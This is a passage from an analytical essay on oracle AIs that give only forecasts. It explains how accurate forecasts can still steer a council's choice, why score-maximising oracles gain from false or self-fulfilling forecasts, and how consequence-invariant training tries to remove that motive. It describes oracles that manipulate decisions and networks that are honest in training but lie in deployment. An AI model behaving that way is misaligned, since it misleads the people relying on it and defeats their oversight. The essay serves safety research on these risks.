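The rule can't exclude other people's plans, because the forecast for the buyouts depends on what the owners will do. So the staff could still ask, "What will the next town have built, given that its flood damage fell by 95 per cent?", and the answer may suit this city just as well. But if the form returns only numbers, somebody has to guess the next town's plan before asking about it, or extract it a letter at a time. With a cap of 120 forecasts, the staff can test a few guesses but can't extract a plan unless it is very short.

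## Can true forecasts steer a choice by what they bring to attention?

An oracle that gives only accurate probabilities for options people wrote can still affect which option they choose. Steering is a systematic effect of the oracle's answers on that choice, beyond what full and accurate information would produce. An oracle can steer without lying or having a motive, because people give more weight to what they notice. The salience of a forecast, outcome or option is how strongly it draws people's attention.

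### Four true forecasts

Suppose the council has narrowed its options to the sea wall and the restored wetlands, and the oracle has forecast four kinds of harm. These figures are invented and replace the earlier ones.

| Outcome by the end of 2050 | Sea wall | Restored wetlands |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flood damage | 10% | 20% |
| Many homes lost | 5% | 15% |
| Cost overrun | 60% | 30% |
| Fall in the fish catch | 40% | 5% |

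Even if every figure in it is correct, a report favours the wall when it gives only the chances of flood damage and lost homes, and favours the wetlands when it gives only the chances of a cost overrun and a smaller fish catch.

Whether a report steers someone depends on what they would choose after seeing all four rows. One councillor gives each outcome 1 penalty point. Her colleague gives 6 points each to flood damage and lost homes, 2 to a cost overrun and 1 to a smaller fish catch. Each councillor votes for the option with the lower expected penalty.

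| Rows in the report | She counts all harms equally | He worries most about floods |
|---|---|---|
| All four | wetlands (0.70 against 1.15) | wall (2.50 against 2.75) |
| Flood damage and lost homes | wall (0.15 against 0.35) | wall (0.90 against 2.10) |
| Cost overrun and fish catch | wetlands (0.35 against 1.00) | wetlands (0.65 against 1.60) |

With full information, she would vote for the wetlands and he would vote for the wall. She votes for the wall instead after reading the report on floods and homes, and he votes for the wetlands after reading the report on costs and fish. Neither has read anything false or changed their values.

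A selective report can come from a sensible rule. Suppose the oracle can report only two outcomes. If it reports the gravest harms, it will probably choose floods and homes, which favour the wall. If it reports the outcomes on which the options differ most in percentage points, it will choose costs and fish, which favour the wetlands. A programmer could adopt either rule without preferring either option. Some rules would consistently favour the same kind of option. For example, an oracle that reports only outcomes with good data will usually include construction costs and often leave out fish, so options whose damage is poorly measured will look better than they are.

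An oracle that did have a motive to steer the choice would have many ways to act on it. It could pick five outcomes from a list of forty in 658,008 ways, which gives it about 19 bits of freedom.

Summarising plans raises a similar difficulty. A good summary has to be reasonably accurate without overloading people with irrelevant information, and Armstrong wrote in *Tools versus agents* that nobody has a safe way to define this. If the definition depends on how people react to the summary, a powerful search will find seductive summaries. If the definition is meant to be objective but omits something people value, such as their autonomy, the search will sacrifice it. The strict evaluation-only design avoids much of this because people write the list of outcomes, but the difficulty returns as soon as the oracle may explain its figures or add warnings.

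### Ways to direct attention

The choice of outcomes is one of at least six ways in which a true report can favour an option.

| What varies | Example | How it can happen without a motive |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes reported | Costs and fish, but not floods | The oracle has more data on some outcomes |
| Order | The wall's 60% chance of an overrun comes first | The program sorts the figures by size |
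| Detail | One row for floods, but separate rows for crabs, herring and shrimp | Fishery records have more categories |
| Wording | "A 10% chance of severe damage" or "a 90% chance of avoiding it" | The model copies the phrasing most common in its training data |
| Time horizon | 2035, before the marsh has matured, or 2100, when the sea may be higher than the wall | The program has a default date |
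| Unrequested warnings | A note about fish beside the wall, but no note about homes beside the wetlands | The oracle warns about any harm with a chance above 35% |

The warning rule in the last row would put two warnings beside the wall and none beside the wetlands, where many more people may lose their homes, even though the rule sounds neutral. The period over which a risk is stated can also change how serious it looks, and a reader might dismiss yearly figures as tiny. If the risk is the same every year from 2033 to 2050, the wall's 10 per cent chance of severe damage is about 0.6 per cent a year and the wetlands' 20 per cent is about 1.2 per cent a year.

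*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists some of the same techniques among the biases in political text written by AI. These techniques include citing only the facts that support one side, omitting background, and stressing a policy's drawbacks while ignoring its benefits.

An oracle with a motive could use whichever technique helped its preferred option in each decision. Staff can test for this in any part of the system that turns forecasts into a written report by giving it the same table with the names of the two options swapped. An even-handed rule will select the same outcomes as before. A program that promotes the wall will switch from floods and homes to costs and fish, because those rows now favour the wall. The test is less useful against a program capable enough to notice that the new table makes no sense.

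Language models already shift emphasis without being asked. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise news interviews and product reviews. On average, about 22 per cent of the summaries changed the sentiment of the original, for example from neutral to negative, and about 6 per cent concentrated too heavily on its beginning. The models were small or already old. The researchers did not test whether such changes affect readers' decisions, but assumed so from earlier work. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) describes news summaries that fit the facts but emphasise a more judgemental reading, even on science and public health.

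### What readers overlook

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what a report leaves out and correct for it. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Participants estimated how often each branch would be the reason a car won't start. Those who saw the full tree attributed 39 per cent of failures to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, and about 8 per cent to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without those three branches. They should therefore have put about 47 per cent under "all other problems", but they put only 14 per cent there.

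Experienced mechanics did better, but they still made only about half the correction they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not fully correct. City engineers would probably notice some missing outcomes that residents would not.

It is less clear why people correct so little. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: missing causes don't come to mind, people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust the tree to be complete. Trust would be reasonable if an expert had drawn the tree. Under any of these explanations, a table without fish would lead the council to think too little about fish.

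*Fault Trees* reports that adding detail to the branches had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made people consider it more important. Separate rows for crabs, herring and shrimp could therefore make the fishery seem more important than a single row would, even if the forecasts implied the same total loss.

In their classic 1981 experiment on wording, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of that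 group chose the first programme, though both versions describe the same results.

Critics have pointed out that "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. In several later experiments, the difference shrank or disappeared when the researchers spelled out both halves. This weakens the result as evidence of irrationality, but an oracle can still use the remedy by stating both chances every time, as in "10 per cent chance of severe damage, 90 per cent chance of none".

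The order in which people see information can also affect their judgement. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. Whichever source people saw first anchored their judgement. Reviews could displace an impression formed by the summary, but not the other way round. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, so a warning may count for more than an equally well-founded reassurance. People also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had influenced them. The participants were only imagining a purchase for a friend, which is very different from voting on a sea wall.

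Similar effects can occur on public issues. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on debated issues, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The attitudes and policy support of those who saw a summary moved towards its position.

### Persuasion with selected facts

Summaries and fault trees are static, but a council might also be able to question the oracle about its figures, and conversation gives a machine more opportunities to persuade.

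Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The most effective of the eight sets of instructions they compared told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while adapting the argument to the person made little difference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that models also persuaded through relevant facts in experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland.

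A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had studied its methods. The AI's effect also faded, from an initial shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That fading wouldn't much help a council that votes within a week.

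Some of those claims were false, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of selection. In the 2025 study, raters judged 81 per cent of claims accurate, and the information-heavy instructions made the most persuasive models less accurate. But the false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

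*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of selective truth. Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they also told it to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points. The effect was smaller partly because the model didn't argue for the theory in 15 per cent of these conversations. In the rest, it kept about 64 per cent of its original effect. About 6 per cent of its claims were still false, so this was not a test of purely true arguments. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression.

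The instruction to be accurate hardly weakened the model's arguments against the theories. This is encouraging, but about nine in ten of the theories were false, so there can't have been many good facts to support them. By contrast, a sea wall and wetlands both have plenty of true facts in their favour. City decisions are probably more like the policy debates that Hackenburg and colleagues used, where models had enough real evidence for either side.

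Paltering is also hard to police. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which persuaders tried to get people to pick a wrong answer. Technically true but misleading statements were associated with greater success, and judges agreed less about which statements belonged in this category than in any other. But only 1.4 per cent of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without false ones. A persuader that is free to lie has little reason to avoid false statements, but an oracle that people regularly check for accuracy might have one.

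All these persuaders were told to persuade and could choose their own words. A strict oracle has no such instructions or freedom, so the results are little evidence of how a bare table of numbers would affect a choice. They are more relevant to a written explanation beside the table. In the 2025 experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message of 200 words, but even the fixed message moved opinions by about 7 points. A short explanation of why the wall's flood figure is 10 per cent could have a similar effect if it gave only the reasons that favoured the wall.

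### When silence counts as bad news

The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that hiding facts can be useless against a sufficiently sceptical audience. He considered a seller who can withhold information about a product but can't misstate it. Buyers can then treat silence as a sign that the information is bad.

Suppose the oracle has a motive to get the wall built, and the council knows this. The chance that the wall would reduce the fish catch is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent. The oracle can print the true figure or leave the row blank. If the council took a blank to mean the average, 25 per cent, the oracle would do best to print 0, 10 or 20 and hide anything higher. But then a blank would mean 30, 40 or 50, averaging 40, so the oracle would do better to print 30 too. That leaves 40 and 50, averaging 45, so it would also print 40. Only 50 is left to hide, and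 a council that follows this reasoning will read a blank as 50 per cent, so the oracle gains nothing by hiding figures.

The argument depends on what the council knows. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the oracle has no fish figure at all. The oracle can then hide a figure of 40 or 50, and the council will read the blank as 30 per cent:

(1/2 × 25% + 1/6 × 45%) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 30%.

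Here 1/2 is the chance that there is no figure, in which case the average is 25 per cent. The 1/6 is the chance that the oracle has a figure of 40 or 50 and hides it.

The argument fails completely if nobody has thought of fish, because there is no blank row to be suspicious of. The fault-tree experiments suggest that such oversights would be common. Even people who know exactly what is missing may not be suspicious enough. In a 2021 paper, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin reported a laboratory version of the game in which people on average judged undisclosed information to be better than it was.

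Suspicion can also mislead when an oracle is honest. If it leaves out the fish catch because that row wasn't on its list, the blank contains no information about fish, and a council that read it as 50 per cent would be penalising the wall without reason.

### Choosing the investigation

Selected information can influence even a perfectly rational reader who knows how it was selected. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with an example involving a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He designs the investigation, but he must report its result truthfully, and the judge knows the design.

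With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would convict exactly the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect one that flags every guilty defendant and also flags 3 in 7 of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it flags 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is guilty with probability

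0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%,

which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty. She has made no error in reasoning, but the investigation hasn't helped her either. She convicts 30 innocent people, whereas without it she would have acquitted 30 guilty ones.

The same problem can arise with 100 cities in place of the defendants, if a wall is the better choice in 30 of them. An oracle built like the prosecutor's investigation would give a wall a 50 per cent chance of being better in 60 cities and no chance in the other 40. If every council builds when the chance is at least 50 per cent, 60 cities build walls, twice as many as should. Yet the oracle is perfectly calibrated, because a wall is better in exactly half of those 60 cities and in none of the other 40. Comparing its forecasts with events would not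 reveal the steering unless somebody also knew that sharper forecasts were possible.

Someone other than the oracle can play the prosecutor's role. A mayor who wants a wall could choose which data the oracle reads or how coarsely it rounds, and then publish those rules. The model requires him to fix the rules in advance. If he can see the results before deciding what to show, the council has reason to interpret silence as Milgrom's buyers do.

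### Fixing the list of outcomes in advance

The most direct defence is for the staff to write the list of outcomes, each with a definition and a date, before they see any forecasts. The oracle must then forecast every outcome for every option, using standard wording and adding nothing else. This prevents it from choosing the outcomes, the amount of detail, the wording or the time horizon, and from giving one-sided warnings. An oracle with a motive could still print a false forecast to discourage the choice of an option, but that is a different problem from steering by attention.

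Whoever writes the list gains some of this power. To limit the mayor's influence, the city could ask people who favour different options to add outcomes separately. For example, supporters of the wetlands would think of fish, while supporters of the wall would think of lost homes. Milgrom and John Roberts found in 1986 that competition between informed people with opposed interests can protect a decision-maker who isn't sceptical enough to protect herself. This competition won't help if a harm affects only people whom no one represents.

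Random order is easy to add. Suppose nine councillors have no firm preference, and each has a 60 per cent chance of voting for whichever option comes first in the table. If they all see the wall first and vote independently, it wins a majority about 73 per cent of the time. If each councillor gets a copy in random order, the wall wins half the time. Order still influences each councillor as much as before, but the effects no longer all push in the same direction.

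The city can also have a few people study the table alone and write down a choice before they discuss it, so that one person's alarm about fish doesn't set everyone's agenda. Councillors could settle their penalty points before they see the forecasts, which stops a dramatic figure from changing how much they think an outcome matters. To measure the influence of the oracle's explanations, staff could show half the readers only the numbers and the other half the numbers with the explanation. A city with ten readers in each group would learn very little, since chance alone typically produces a difference of about 22 percentage points between the groups if votes are evenly split. A company that serves hundreds of cities could pool the results and detect much smaller effects.

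Telling readers about a motive helps if somebody knows the motive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them with facts and conceal that aim. It moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label saying that they were talking to an AI made little difference, with a shift of 13.1 points, but the shift fell to 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that AI may present information selectively, including one that named the side the AI was instructed to support. An honest oracle has no persuasive instructions to reveal, and a motive that arose by accident in training wouldn't appear in its instructions.

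None of these defences can restore an outcome that nobody listed. Suppose the staff forget outcomes about as often as Bond, Carlson and Keeney's participants forgot objectives, with an even and independent chance of missing each of the four harms. The 16 possible lists are then equally likely, and only one contains all four harms. Three of the lists would lead the councillor who counts all harms equally to choose the wall instead of the wetlands, and one would be empty.

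A catch-all row could help the staff notice the gap. They might define it as "any other harm that costs the city or its residents over 50 million dollars". If the oracle gives this a 40 per cent chance for the wall and 5 per cent for the wetlands, the staff know they have missed something important about the wall. They can then name possible harms one at a time. Each named harm gets its own row and no longer counts towards the catch-all, so when they name the fish catch, the wall's catch-all figure falls sharply. The oracle never has to suggest anything, but the staff may run out of guesses or forecasts before they find the right harm. The row would also miss a loss below 50 million dollars, or one that people don't measure in money.

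The quicker remedy is to let the oracle add outcomes, which an evaluation-only oracle may do because an outcome is not an option. If the staff have listed only flood damage and lost homes, adding either the cost overrun or the fish catch would change the equal-points councillor's vote from the wall to the wetlands, which she would choose with full information. But adding outcomes could also mislead her colleague. If the staff have listed only flood damage and the fish catch, he correctly prefers the wall, by 1.00 to 1.25. Adding the cost overrun but not the lost homes would change his vote to the wetlands, by 1.85 to 2.20. Forecasting every added outcome for both options would not prevent this, because the oracle would still choose which outcomes to add.

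## Would an oracle have a reason to steer, and can training remove it?

A reporting rule can steer a council even if nothing in the system favours either option. An oracle would have a motive to steer if it chose its forecasts partly for their effects. Designers could create that motive unintentionally by rewarding the oracle for accuracy, which looks harmless.

### The forecast nobody tests

The usual way to reward accuracy is with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and the result into a number. A simple one is

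score = 1 − (forecast − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p* and the oracle prints *f*, its expected score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (f − p)².

The last term is the penalty for a false forecast, and it disappears only when f = p. Economists call a rule strictly proper if the true probability earns a higher expected score than any other answer, as it does here. The middle term is the loss from the event's unpredictability. It is 0.25 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. A weather forecaster cannot reduce that loss, but an oracle that advises on a decision can, because its forecasts affect which option people take, and only the chosen option produces a result to score.

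Suppose option A would succeed 50 per cent of the time and option B 10 per cent, and the council chooses the option with the higher forecast.

| What the oracle prints | Option taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 10% (both true) | A | 0.75 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 0.91 |
| A 50%, B 51% | B | 0.74 |

The oracle can falsely give A a 5 per cent chance without penalty, because the council then rejects A and the estimate is never tested. The council takes B instead, which is a fifth as likely to work as A. The oracle's record still looks excellent, since the options it rates at 10 per cent succeed 10 per cent of the time. Exaggerating B's chances would hurt that record, because the council would take B and test the estimate.

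The reward favours predictable options, whether they are good or bad. If A succeeded 95 per cent of the time, true forecasts would earn 0.95 and the oracle would gain nothing by making A look worse than it is. A strict oracle, which only fills in a table, can still have a reason to steer. With the nine forecasts in the first flood table, the average expected score is 0.86 if the city builds the wall, 0.85 if it chooses the buyouts and 0.83 if it chooses the wetlands. An oracle that maximised its score would therefore make the buyouts and the wetlands look worse than they are, so that the city builds the wall.

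Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010. It also affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders in these markets forecast the results of each option, the decision-maker uses the final forecasts to choose, and forecasts about the other options don't count. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. Each trader's pay depends on how much they improve on the previous forecast. If this trader reports her beliefs, the company picks wind, where she has improved nothing, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, she steers the company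 towards solar, the option she believes the market misjudged, and can expect to earn 2/9.

### Repairs and what they cost

One fix is to choose partly at random and adjust the scores. Suppose the council takes the option with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other option 10 per cent of the time. It then divides each score by the probability of taking that option.

| How the council chooses and scores | Expected score, true forecasts | Expected score, A falsely called 5% |
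|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher forecast | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Takes it 90% of the time, plain scores | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Takes it 90% of the time, adjusted scores | 1.66 | 1.46 |

The middle row shows that random choice alone isn't enough. If an option had a 10 per cent chance of being taken, the adjustment multiplies the score for its forecast by ten, which makes up for scoring that forecast only a tenth of the time. The oracle can therefore expect the same total as if the city had taken both options and scored both forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) states the same result for any number of options. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies scores of this kind to simulated learning agents, so the method isn't limited to paid human experts.

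The council must sometimes take the option that looks worse, which in the example lowers its chance of success from 50 to 46 per cent. Chen and colleagues show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable if forecasters are to have the same incentives as in an ordinary prediction market, because every option must have some chance of being chosen. The council could reduce the random share to 1 per cent and lose only 0.4 percentage points, but it would then multiply the rare scores by a hundred, and the oracle's total would depend mostly on a few lucky or unlucky draws. The council must also be willing to act on the random choice. Few people would let a lottery commit them to a flood defence they expected to fail, and nobody should if failure could be catastrophic.

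*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the lottery. It assumes that the decision-maker has some evidence of her own about one of the options. She scores the forecasts against that evidence instead of the eventual result, so the reward doesn't depend on her decision. For example, a city might run a private wave-tank test of the wall. This works only as well as the test predicts what a real storm would do, and the city has no similar test for whether people will move away.

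Another approach is to ask for a recommendation and pay according to how well it turns out. Chen and colleagues show that this can work without random choice when the decision-maker wants the highest expected value. In 2020, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer worked out which scoring rules reward both the best recommendation and an honest forecast for it. Their answer amounts to selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the expert buys a small quantity at every price from 0 up to the forecast *f*. The expert's expected profit is

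f × p − f²/2,

which is highest when f = p, where it equals p²/2. That is 0.125 for option A and 0.005 for option B, so the expert recommends A and gives it 50 per cent. Unlike the first scoring rule, this one pays more when the recommended option is more likely to succeed.

The shares are a poor fit for an evaluation-only oracle because they require the oracle to choose an option and the council to put all its values into one measure of success. Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that such rules can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended option, so the oracle has no strict incentive to be honest in the rest of the table. The oracle also gains if the option it picks succeeds, as a low-bandwidth oracle does.

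In 2024 Rubi Hudson proposed that two predictors compete, with each receiving its own score minus the other's. Suppose both know the facts, and the council takes the option with the highest forecast from either. If one gives option A a 5 per cent chance of success and the other truthfully says 50, the council takes A and the first predictor loses by 0.20. If both understate A's chances, the council takes B and they tie, but either could then gain 0.20 by telling the truth about A. Neither has a reason to steer the council towards a predictable option, because predictability raises both scores equally. In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, this kind of training improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

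The weak point is the assumption that both predictors have the same information. The solar and wind market also pays one forecast's score minus another's, and the trader gains from a false forecast because she knows something about solar that the market's forecast doesn't reflect. The predictors also must not collude, which is harder to guarantee if they are copies of one model.

These repairs all assume that the forecaster only wants a good score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who care about the decision itself, such as someone who misreports demand for a product so that her own division gets the research budget. It proposes compensating the expert for decisions against her interests, so that she no longer minds which one the company makes. To do this, the company needs to know her interests. If an oracle had picked up a goal by accident in training,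 nobody would know what to compensate it for.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

An oracle's forecast can also come true because people read it. If it predicts that a share price will rise, investors may rush to buy and push the price up. The researchers Rubi and Johannes point out on the Alignment Forum that a highly trusted oracle could just as accurately predict a fall, because people would then sell. A forecast that stays accurate after people react to it is called a fixed point.

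The same could happen in the city's low districts. Suppose the council restores the wetlands and the oracle forecasts the chance that 1,000 people will leave. If residents read a figure below 50 per cent, the true chance is 20 per cent. If they read a higher figure, they worry about being left among empty houses, and the true chance is 95 per cent. Forecasts of 20 and 95 per cent would therefore both be accurate. The first earns an expected score of 0.84 and the second 0.95, so an oracle that maximised its score would print the second, which makes the departures more likely.

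The highest-scoring forecast may be inaccurate. Suppose that 50 per cent is the only forecast that would be accurate once printed, and that every 10 points added to the forecast raise the true chance by 6 points. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.75. Printing 100 per cent instead raises the true chance to only 80 per cent, so the forecast is wrong, but it scores 0.80 on average. Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2023 that this is a general problem with proper scoring rules when forecasts affect events.

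Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by answering as if nobody would read the forecast. To train one, its operators hide a small random share of its answers until the events are over, and reward it only on those. This would also deal with the untested option, because a hidden forecast can't affect which option the council takes. But the council would have to make those decisions without help, and training would be slow. Rubi and Johannes point out that people who can't see an answer are likely to ask the same question again in other words, and the second answer then influences the event that decides the first one's score. The fixed points can also return when there are two such oracles. If two companies each ask their own oracle about the price of computer chips, each forecast leaves out its own effect but includes the other's, and the forecasts may settle on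 a self-fulfilling price.

### The incentive to attract easy questions

An oracle that maximises its total score over many questions has a reason to influence which questions people ask. Suppose the council will ask 20 follow-up questions about whichever project it chooses. If it chooses a dull project, the oracle can be 99 per cent certain of each answer. If it chooses an ambitious one, each answer is an even chance. The oracle can expect to score about 4.8 more points with the dull project. A single forecast can lose at most 1 point, so the oracle would gain by giving a completely false answer today if that was enough to get the dull project chosen.

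Rubi and Johannes note that the direction in which an oracle would steer depends on how it is scored. An oracle that maximises total accuracy has an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises total error has an incentive to make people stop asking. An oracle also has an incentive to make its unresolved forecasts look accurate. If it once gave the new marsh an 80 per cent chance of failing, a gloomy forecast ten years later could persuade the council to stop maintaining the marsh, and the marsh's failure would make the old forecast look better.

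A myopic oracle considers only the score for its current answer, so it has no reason to do either. Rubi and Johannes think myopia may well be the default result of much oracle training, but they know of no way to make it more likely. Myopia also doesn't solve the problems of untested options and self-fulfilling forecasts, because both can improve the score for a single answer.

### Training without consequences

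All these incentives require the oracle to receive a score that its own answers have influenced. If it trains only on records of past events, its forecasts can't change the results, so it scores best by reporting the true probabilities. But more than one kind of oracle does well in such training. One reports its estimates. Another gives whichever answer it works out will score best. On old records that is always the honest answer, so the two behave differently only when people start to act on their answers.

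Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect the first kind. Both kinds have to estimate the probabilities, but the second also has to do further calculations that don't improve its score in training. However, a capable predictor makes many choices while it works, such as which evidence to examine, and training favours whatever makes those choices improve accuracy. Such a predictor might use a new way of improving its score as soon as one appears. Rubi and Johannes also thought that an oracle blind to all effects of its forecasts was unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no way to train for it.

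LawZero's consequence-invariant training is an attempt to remove an oracle's reason to steer. It trains the Predictor to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by updating a prior (a starting set of beliefs) on a fixed body of data. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor gives exactly those probabilities. Bengio and colleagues (2026) also forbid the effects of the Predictor's answers in deployment from influencing the loss, the rule that updates the network, or the choice among saved versions of it. Results that people observe later may enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

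In the example with options A and B, the training target for A is the probability supported by the data, whether or not any council ever takes A. The Predictor gets no reward for leading the council to B.

The ban on choosing between versions also rules out a city replacing its oracle whenever forecasts for finished projects score badly, because that selects on the results of deployment. If many cities did this for long enough, the surviving versions would tend to be the ones that had led councils to predictable projects. The original incentive would then return, even though no programmer had written it.

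Bengio and colleagues also define mathematically what it means for training to ignore consequences. They consider ways of relabelling the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and require training to treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the forecast influences each step. We can simplify this by supposing that the chance of a step to the right equals the forecast probability, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast in that range is then self-fulfilling. A Predictor could bring the marker to position 5 by forecasting "right" whenever it was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above.

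Swapping left and right changes nothing about the past or the prior, so a Predictor with the required symmetry must give mirror-image answers. If it forecasts a 70 per cent chance of a step to the right from position 3, it must forecast 30 per cent from position −3. Steering towards 5 requires pushing right from both positions, so the symmetry rules it out, but it still allows steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. It is also hard to check from outside whether training meets the definition.

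### The bound and its two factors

Removing the reward for steering doesn't prove that no Predictor will steer, since training could still produce a dangerous one by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind a guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that always declines to answer. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training has produced one:

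chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

To define the two factors, they sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training losses.

- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are random, as they are before training begins. The paper writes it as R_shell.
- C is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. The paper writes it as C_bad.

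If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous within each band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then at most one in a million is dangerous within each band after training. The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is an average across the bands, so it is also at most one in a million. This is essentially the whole proof, and most of the difficulty is in showing that the initial share and the multiplier are small.

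| Claim | Its status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The ideal forecasts don't depend on which of several equivalent futures anyone prefers | Proved, relative to the prior |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proved, assuming that C has a finite limit |
| R is small | Argued, because serious harm needs many coordinated errors |
| C is small | Argued, because training never rewards consequences |
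| Training brings the Predictor close to the ideal forecasts | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| The ideal forecasts, behind a guardrail, are safe enough | Assumed |

Bengio and colleagues argue for a small R using the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users badly, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 important messages for each. If a Predictor has a 1 per cent chance of each error, and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10 to the power −20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

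But that number is tiny almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. A Predictor that had learned to underestimate one kind of psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and if 1 per cent of Predictors had that flaw, the share would be 1 per cent. The paper acknowledges that its estimate can fail if dangerous errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises. R is also very hard to measure. A random network almost never forecasts as well as a trained one, so sampling would find hardly any examples in the bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

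The theorem also gives little assurance about a single bad decision by a council. The case for a small R covers harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. A false 5 per cent for option A is only one error, but it could change what the city builds. The protection against that is never rewarding the falsehood, so it depends on how strictly the developers keep deployment results out of training.

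### Hidden goals, unspoken knowledge and biased data

One objection is that the network might develop a goal that is not part of the training loss. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal is dangerous only if it leads to a sustained pattern of false forecasts, which is rare among networks with similar losses and which training does not directly favour. This reply is persuasive if the loss covers the questions people will ask in deployment. The paper requires training to give real weight to questions about harm, but no training run can include all of them. A network that answered every training question honestly, and gave false answers only to questions it recognised as real, would have a very low measured loss. Rubi and Johannes's second kind of oracle would pass training in the same way.

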